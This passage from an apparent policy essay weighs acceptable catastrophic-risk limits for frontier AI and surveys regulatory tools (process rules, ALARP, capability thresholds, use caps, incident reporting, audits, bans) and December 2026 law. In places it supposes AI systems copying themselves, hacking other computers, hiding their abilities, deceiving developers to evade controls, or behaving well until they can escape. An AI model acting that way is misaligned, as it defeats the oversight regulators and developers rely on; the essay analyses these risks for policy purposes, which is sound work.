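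He concedes that "safe" is too vague to be a legal requirement. He would at least ask for proof that a system won't do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, though he says this wouldn't show that it was harmless. *Affirmative safety* (2024) instead proposes that regulators set a numerical limit for each type of risk and that developers have to show they stay below it. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These limits have no stated time period, so we can't tell whether they are stricter than 1 in 10,000 per year.

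Price defends an unequal burden of proof with a principle he calls "big bang, low bar": the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so serious. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

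Suppose sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is 200 times as bad as keeping a healthy one in hospital. A doctor should then keep in anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above about 1 in 200. By the same reasoning, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is right for an AI system if extinction would be about 10,000 times as bad as going without the system. The right limit therefore depends on the system's benefits as well as the size of the possible harm.

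Price's principle also concerns when to take a risk seriously, which requires less evidence than justifying a ban. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a gas leak is a good reason to send an engineer, but not to demolish the building.

One objection is that anyone could block anything by claiming it might destroy the world, as with the dropped pencil. Price replies that we must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI as a whole, but it is weaker for a particular model, because someone very worried about future AI may think this year's model is almost certainly harmless.

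### The cost of waiting

If regulators enforced Russell's rule with a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would have to block frontier models, because no developer could show that its model's risk is below that limit. The rule would still allow harmless technologies such as kettles, but blocking frontier AI could lead to deaths if AI would have helped to cure diseases.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on the harm of delaying deployment. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but refusing it is also dangerous.

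His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If success added only 20 years, x could be at most 33%.

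Those figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make it safer, and finds that a delay, typically of a few years, is often worthwhile. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and waiting usually gains little if safety hardly improves.

Running a system at the threshold for a year would cause an expected 800,000 deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so the system would have to prevent about 1.3% of all deaths to offset that risk. A system that writes advertisements wouldn't come close, but one that led to a cure for heart disease could prevent far more deaths than that.

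This comparison counts only people alive today, as Bostrom's does. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately. He notes his earlier finding that even very long delays that reduce the risk of extinction can be justified if we count future people.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides about his own operation, while a company that releases a dangerous system decides for everyone. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. However, the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either. Haggstrom's objection favours waiting only if it is worse to impose a new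 danger on people than to leave them with an old one. Medicine and law usually treat it as worse, but that is a moral judgement that Bostrom's calculations can't settle.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return. He starts from the value Americans place on their own safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

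At this price, avoiding a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing every future year is worth about $25 a year. Running a system at the threshold for one year would therefore be justified if it permanently raised the average American's consumption by $25 a year, or about 0.06%.

The value of larger gains depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6. With γ at 2, the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better.

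Suppose an AI system would immediately and permanently raise everyone's consumption, but carried a one-off risk of extinction. The highest risk worth taking is 1 minus today's well-being divided by well-being after the rise. With γ at 2, doubling consumption raises well-being from 6 to 6.5, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Permanent rise in consumption | Acceptable risk if γ = 1 | If γ = 2 | If γ = 3 |
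|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Doubling | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

Curvature hardly changes the acceptable risk when the benefit is small, but changes it greatly when the benefit is large. Jones finds the same in a fuller model, in which consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. The highest acceptable one-off risk is 35% if γ is just above 1, 4.9% if it is 2, and 1.9% if it is 3. If AI also halved the death rate, the limits for γ of 2 and 3 would rise to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

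Even the lowest of these figures, 1.9%, equals the risk from about 190 years at the threshold. This could mean that the threshold is far too strict, but only for a system that would bring such growth. Jones gives 10% as an example of extraordinarily fast growth, and says he aims to show which assumptions matter, not to calculate an exact answer.

The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. If we counted extinction as ten times worse than he does, the 4.9% would fall to about 0.5%. Giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also lengthens lives, the figure rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because future generations would live longer too.

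In Jones's fuller model, society must use AI now or never. He notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has reduced the risk, and cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that delay can be the best choice when a technology's harms are hard to reverse. Houlden (2024), in an essay also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results and that, with the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

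People with different incomes would also disagree about the gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times her consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times. For the same 1% rise, the poorer person would accept a risk of about 1 in 250 and the richer one about 1 in 1,300. But the poorer person would accept that risk only if she got her share of the gains, which a company can't promise.

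A government could use reasoning like this to defend a weaker limit as a social choice. But the developer would then have to show that its system will bring the benefits, and a forecast of 10% growth is no easier to verify than a forecast of extinction.

### If others will release theirs anyway

Jones's calculations are for a planner who decides for everyone. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI "a big if". A company that holds back its system can't stop its rivals from releasing theirs, so it may argue that releasing its system should be compared with what would happen if it didn't.

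Suppose a careful developer's system has a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe and a reckless rival's has a 1% risk. If the careful system takes all the rival's customers and the rival gives up, the total risk falls from 1% to 0.1%. If both companies release their systems, it rises to about 1.1%. The careful developer's release therefore lowers the total risk only if it has more than a 10% chance of keeping the rival's system off the market and doesn't make the rival hurry.

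The argument can be sound, and it would be foolish to ignore a worse system that is certain to appear. But even in the best outcome here, the risk is ten times the threshold. The developer could claim that its system is less dangerous than its rival's, but not that it is safe. The developer would also be the one estimating how reckless its rival is, and it has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

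As Koessler and colleagues warned, every company could use the others as its excuse. A company may also accept more risk than humanity should. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to accept even more. Sharing safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because a selfish developer might deploy as soon as the odds improved a little.

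According to NDTV, Russell says that nearly all the leading AI chief executives have admitted the risk is enormous, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. If he is right, they might all agree to wait if they trusted each other to do the same. A regulator with authority over all of them could make them wait and wouldn't have to accept the competition argument from any of them. It would still have to consider developers in other countries.

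### Is a limit useful if nobody can verify it?

Some people would drop the number. Littlewood and Strigini describe safety practitioners they respect who think that nobody can estimate the probability of failure from design faults. These practitioners consider demands for such figures a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion", and would rather improve the way engineers check their work. Critics of AI forecasts similarly think that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

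Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two ways of checking software requires judging which would make accidents less likely, and that is a judgement about probability. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even though they usually don't say how much.

A limit can be useful even if no one can show that a system meets it, because showing that a system exceeds it may be much easier. Suppose the best estimate of a system's risk is 1 in 100 per year, uncertain by a factor of about 14 either way, as in the ransomware model. Even the low end, 1 in 1,400, is well above the limit. Near misses can also count against a system. *Affirmative safety* quotes Richard Feynman's comment, about the damage to the *Challenger*'s seals on earlier flights, that surviving a danger once doesn't guarantee surviving it again "unless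 it is completely understood".

A limit also helps engineers set targets for the parts of a system. Suppose a developer allows half of the threshold (1 in 20,000 per year) for loss of control, and expects its model to attempt something catastrophic once every five years. Its safeguards can then miss no more than one attempt in 4,000. About 12,000 simulated attempts without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence, if the simulations were realistic. The developer still couldn't show that its estimate of one attempt every five years was right, but it would know how good its safeguards had to be. Koessler and colleagues add that a common limit helps a company spend its safety budget consistently, because separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology could accidentally allow very different levels of risk.

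The limit can also make a developer's doubt public. A developer might report that it is only 60% confident that its system meets the limit, and other people could then argue about whether that is enough. Littlewood and Strigini say one advantage of using probabilities is that they can reveal, before a system enters service, how little confidence anyone should have in it. Setting the limit in advance also prevents the developer from deciding after its tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

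But a company that needs a low number has a strong incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues warn that the subjectivity of risk estimates lets companies reach the results they want and make them look plausible. Suppose a developer thinks its system's risk is 1 in 500 per year, based on multiplying five uncertain factors. If it halves each factor, which an outsider would find hard to challenge, the estimate falls to 1 in 16,000 and the system appears to meet the limit.

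Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, or requiring companies to use outside assessors, with a different one for each step of the risk. An assessor who sees only one of the five factors can't easily tell how low it has to be for the system to pass. The researchers also recommend treating a limit on risk as one consideration among several until estimates become more reliable. A developer that admits to 60% confidence could still argue for release on other grounds, such as the system's benefits, and would have less reason to invent a better number.

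## What can a regulator require when compliance cannot be measured?

A regulator that can't measure a system's risk can still make rules about things it can check, such as how engineers built the system, what it can do, and how many people use it. Aviation regulators have regulated software this way for decades. But a developer could follow every rule and still have a dangerous system if the things the regulator checks have little to do with the danger.

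### Rules about how engineers work

Aircraft makers usually write flight software under a standard called DO-178C, which assigns software a level based on what would happen if it failed. Software whose failure could cause a crash goes into Level A, which has the strictest rules, while software whose failure wouldn't affect safety goes into Level E, which has almost none. At the higher levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, have independent colleagues check more of the work, and test the code more thoroughly. At Level A, their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

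The developer never has to show that the software meets a particular failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote the standard's warning that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate. They approve of this warning, because software doesn't wear out as metal does, and a long run without failure can be poor evidence about the next day. Suppose a program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. A thousand copies running over the same period would run for a total of 35 million hours without revealing the fault. An engineer who checked how the program handles dates might find the fault without running the program.

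Littlewood and Strigini, who criticised this kind of certification, reply that good practice doesn't guarantee a good result and that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. They call it "astonishing" that engineers who rely on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, still disagree about how dependable a system is when its makers have followed the recommendations. Some people have cited Littlewood and Strigini's own work to defend such certification, arguing that regulators were right not to ask for proof of such low failure rates because nobody can provide it.

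The leap-year example shows that hours of testing can mislead, but not that following DO-178C gets the failure rate down to one in a billion per hour. The best evidence that the process works is the low accident rate of aircraft built under it, and AI developers have no comparable record.

A process rule would also be harder to apply to AI. A developer can't trace a safety requirement to particular lines of code, because a neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no engineer wrote any of them to meet a requirement. A regulator could still apply strict rules to the ordinary software around the model and to how the developer collects data, runs tests and responds to problems, but experts don't yet agree on what those rules should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most risk standards for AI were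 written for narrow systems, and that the practices now emerging for frontier models often conflict with established risk management.

The regulator could instead set a goal and let each developer argue how its system meets that goal. Safety cases come from this kind of regulation. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases would lose the flexibility that justified using them. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided. A fixed checklist is easier to enforce but goes out of date quickly when developers replace their models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini add that schemes based on compliance give companies little reason to learn whether their methods work.

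### Limits on what developers may claim

A regulator can also refuse to accept claims of failure rates below a set limit, whatever evidence the developer offers. The strictest level in IEC 61508 covers rates of dangerous failure between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour, and the standard has no level for lower rates. The AI threshold, at about 1.1 in 100 million per hour, falls just outside the strictest level. According to the standard's guidance, reproduced by Daniels and Tudor, that level needs 300 million hours of failure-free running for 95% confidence. This is about 34,000 years, close to the 30,000 years calculated earlier for the AI threshold.

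Other limits are stricter. The British nuclear guidelines mentioned earlier allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and DO-178C gives software no numerical credit. Daniels and Tudor also report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency won't accept careful development as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

Such limits force designers to add other protection. At Sizewell B, regulators accepted only a modest reliability figure for the computer, so the simpler backup had to supply the rest of the required reliability. Suppose a regulator let no AI developer claim that a monitoring model misses fewer than one dangerous action in 100. A developer that expected one catastrophic attempt a year would then have to reduce the risk by another factor of 100 in some other way, perhaps by cutting the system off from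 the equipment it would need to cause a catastrophe. The limit would also stop a company from reaching the threshold by quietly lowering its estimate of how often the monitor fails.

But a limit on claims only rules out the most extreme figures, and the figures it allows may still be wrong. Developers may start to claim the best permitted figure by default, without much evidence. They could also multiply the permitted figures for several safeguards together, even if a shared weakness could defeat those safeguards at once, so the regulator would also need a limit for the whole set. If that limit allowed no claim below 1 in 10,000 per year for a complete system, nobody could claim to meet the threshold, and the rule would amount to a ban.

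According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's new law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements made in good faith. A developer that sincerely believed an unsupported estimate might therefore escape punishment.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries combine a fixed limit with a rule that companies must reduce risk further wherever they reasonably can. Koessler and colleagues trace this rule, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to a 1974 British law. In a typical version, a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million needs no further action. Between the two, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth. Regulators use versions of the rule in nuclear power,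 spaceflight and shipping. Critics call it vague and say it can discourage innovation or make companies harmfully cautious.

The rule works poorly when the possible loss is human extinction. Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life implies about $10 million for a person with forty years left. A safeguard that lowered the yearly extinction risk by one in a billion would save an expected eight lives a year, worth $80 million. The developer would have to buy it even at several times that price, because the rule excuses only costs that are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A safeguard that halved a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be worth $4 trillion a year. If we also count the future people who would never exist, the loss may have no upper bound, and then no safeguard would be too expensive.

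The most effective safeguard is to leave the system switched off, which forgoes whatever good it would have done. Applying ALARP therefore still requires deciding whether the benefits justify the risk. A government could make the rule workable by putting a finite price on extinction, but the price it chose would largely determine the answer.

These calculations also require the developer to know how much each safeguard reduces the risk. A new monitor that halves the risk is worth $4 trillion a year if the risk is 1 in 10,000, but only $400 million a year if the risk is 1 in 100 million. The developer would therefore need to know the total risk, which nobody can measure.

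Engineers often decide what is practicable by looking at what other careful companies do. A regulator could do the same for AI without estimating any risk, since companies can hardly call a measure impracticable if a rival has already committed to it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies, and the median score was 18%. Requiring every company to adopt the best practice found in the group on each point would raise the median to 54%, at least on paper, which is still far short of full marks.

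### Capability thresholds

A regulator could use an AI system's measured abilities as a stand-in for its risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability that terrorists acquire a biological weapon with the system's help. It would then build a risk model that traces the steps from an ability to the harm, and use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers can check a new system against it without estimating the risk again.

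Koessler and colleagues would weigh the risk estimate alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having more than one line of defence, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A company could keep a capability threshold that is too loose according to its risk model, if it had good reason to distrust the model or if the capability had large benefits. They also describe a milder use of the risk limit. An estimate above it wouldn't automatically stop a release, but the company would have to notify its board or the regulator, or carry out more thorough tests.

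Capability thresholds are more practical than risk limits because they depend on what testers can observe. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the system and how well society defends itself. If there were more attackers, the risk would rise even if the system's test scores stayed the same. Like an inability argument, a threshold also covers only the abilities that someone thought to list and testers managed to draw out.

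At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies that followed rarely connected those thresholds to an acceptable level of risk. None of the twelve companies whose policies they studied stated the most risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some defined only the severity. xAI, for instance, specified more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but did not say what probability of such an attack it would accept.

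Most of the thresholds were also vague, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. An exception was one of OpenAI's, which applied if AI allowed the company to make a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get past the model's refusals. Without such a standard, an outside assessor can't tell whether a company that has crossed a threshold has strong enough safeguards.

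Companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider how much risk they would add to what rivals were already causing, so one careless company could lower the standard for the others. Only four of the twelve companies got at least half marks for a commitment to stop development if their safeguards weren't good enough. Anthropic was one of them, but it has since dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

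Legislators often use an even simpler stand-in, the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warn, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models may exceed the EU's threshold within a few years.

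### Limits on use

A regulator could cap the number of users or copies, or how long a system may work without a person approving its actions. If risk is proportional to use, cutting use to a tenth cuts the risk to a tenth, whatever the risk was to begin with. The EU code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A developer might open a model to vetted users first, let more people in as monitoring results arrive, and hold back the model's weights so that nobody can download it.

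Inspectors can use the developer's records to check whether it has kept to a cap on the number of users. But a system that is waiting for a chance to escape may need only one, so limiting it to a tenth of the users might not reduce the danger much. It might also behave well until it was in wide use, so the early stages of the release would be falsely reassuring.

The regulator could also order a halt as soon as it learns of a precursor, such as an unauthorised attack on someone else's computer. Suppose each precursor leads to extinction with probability c, and the regulator permanently shuts down the system after the first one. The total risk from such events is then at most c, however often the system would have caused them and however many people use it. If inspectors notice only half of the precursors, this limit roughly doubles, because on average two will happen before the halt.

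This removes the need to know how often precursors occur, but the regulator still has to know c. If c were 1 in 1,000, even a permanent halt after the first precursor could leave a total risk ten times the yearly threshold. Developers would also want to repair the system and restart it, and each restart adds as much as another 1 in 1,000. Ten restarts in a year could bring the yearly risk close to 1 in 100.

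The calculation assumes that every route to extinction passes through an event that people usually survive. That assumption fails if the first visible failure is the catastrophe itself, because nobody would be left to report it. Aircraft software became safer because people survived its faults and engineers could then fix them, and other dangerous industries also improved gradually by studying their accidents. Stelling and colleagues give further reasons why learning from accidents may not work for AI: a model's abilities may improve faster than its safeguards, the model may conceal what it can do, and competition may push companies to release it before they have learned enough from the last incident.

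Reporting rules therefore need to cover events in which nobody was hurt. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws in Illinois, New York and California. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. All three shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But three of the four kinds of incident reportable in Illinois require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Break-ins like those Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would apparently not be reportable there unless someone was hurt or the model had used that kind of deception.

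The EU code makes more use of near misses. Developers who sign it must consider near misses when they look for new risks, and reassess their safety policy if one suggests that a model's risk is unacceptable. They must also restrict or withdraw a model if necessary. The code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report one.

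### Paying for the harm

Liability rules don't require a regulator to estimate risk in advance. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to estimate the risk itself and spend money to reduce it. This works only if the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. Its owners would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

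Compulsory insurance can reduce the gap, because an insurer with more money than the company would charge for the extra risk and might inspect the company's safeguards first. Insurers do this well for house fires, which are common enough to provide records and small enough to pay for. They have no records of extinction, couldn't pay for it, and have no reason to charge for covering it, since they would never receive a claim.

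Liability and insurance may still help indirectly, if the safeguards that prevent survivable accidents also prevent fatal ones. Courts could strengthen this effect by making a company pay extra for an incident that might have become a catastrophe. But the right amount would depend on how likely the incident was to become one, which is again the unknown c.

Current penalties are small in comparison. Under the Illinois law, a first violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million each. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so for them these fines are less than 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which gives people who are harmed no new right to sue.

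### Outside audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The yearly audits begin in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may forbid taking notes or removing material. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

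An audit would make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety policy, but the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The law requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk in a published policy and to follow that policy, so a company with lax thresholds could pass the audit by keeping to them. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack auditing experience.

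An outside evaluator who tests the model can discover things that aren't in any company document. The EU code requires developers to give suitable evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The requirement doesn't apply if a model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Independent evaluators still face the same statistical limits as the developer's testers.

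### Prohibition until someone shows that it is safe

The regulator could ban a system until its developer has shown that it is safe. Stuart Russell and OpenAI's leaders have proposed versions of this. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

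Regulators already apply a rule like this to new medicines. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a particular serious reaction, the regulator can be 95% confident that the reaction affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. The rule works because companies can run the trials it requires. If a similar rule banned frontier AI until its yearly risk of catastrophe was shown to be below 1 in 10,000, no feasible trial could end the ban. Scientific consensus might end it, but AI researchers would need evidence as strong as physicists had that colliders were safe.

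A ban removes the risk from the banned system without anyone having to measure it. The regulator only has to verify that nobody is building or running the system. That is easiest for models that need enormous data centres, and much harder for models whose weights are already public or that a company trains abroad. A ban on release alone would leave much of the danger in place, because a system could cause harm before any customer used it. AISI's agents and Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests.

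### The law in December 2026

No law or agreement discussed here sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The EU's rules come closest to banning a model until its developer shows that it is safe. The AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the risk is acceptable.

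Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Risk estimates may be entirely in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code. For the main risks, developers must define measurable risk levels based on a model's abilities, and may add risk estimates. They must also include a safety margin for missed abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but the code doesn't specify how large it should be. Its examples of safeguards include methods that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", but it doesn't require them. The code also states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the EU's AI Office could still disagree with a developer's judgement.

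The American state laws set thresholds for the harm but not for its probability. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Latham & Watkins says that $1 billion in property damage also qualifies, and that California and New York use the same definition. The definition doesn't settle whether a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is "material", so a developer could argue that it isn't, even for extinction.

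The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September, he and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that ignored the accord wouldn't be breaking the law.

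| Law or agreement | Position in December 2026 | Main requirement | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Under the code, go ahead only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | None |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety policy and report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster reporting | None |
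| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure from January 2027, safety policies and audits from January 2028 | Similar to New York's, with a yearly audit | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None reported |

### What the regulator would have to verify

A regulator can combine several of these requirements, which is most useful when they have different weaknesses. For example, a capability threshold and an audit could both depend on the developer's list of dangerous abilities, and so both miss an ability that nobody had listed. A cap on use would still limit some of the harm from that ability.

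| Requirement | What someone must verify | What it assures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | How engineers did their work | The developer took recognised precautions | Whether the precautions were enough |
| Limits on claims | The figures a developer relies on | No decision depends on an extreme figure | Whether the permitted figures are true |
| ALARP | What each further safeguard would cost and achieve | The developer made every reasonable reduction | How much risk remains |
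| Capability thresholds | What the system can do with the best available help | Dangerous abilities on the list trigger safeguards | Unlisted dangers, and the risk at each level of ability |
| Limits on use | Numbers of users and copies, and what the system may do | Less exposure to whatever risk exists | Dangers that need only one opportunity |
| Precursor reports and halts | Incidents, including harmless ones | Use stops after a warning | Catastrophes that come without a warning |
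| Liability and insurance | Who caused a harm, and whether they can pay | Developers have a financial reason to prevent survivable harm | Whether the same safeguards would prevent extinction |
| Outside audit | The auditor's independence and access | The developer kept to its stated policy | Whether the policy was strict enough |
| Prohibition until shown safe | That nobody builds or runs the system | No risk from that system while the ban holds | What evidence could end the ban |
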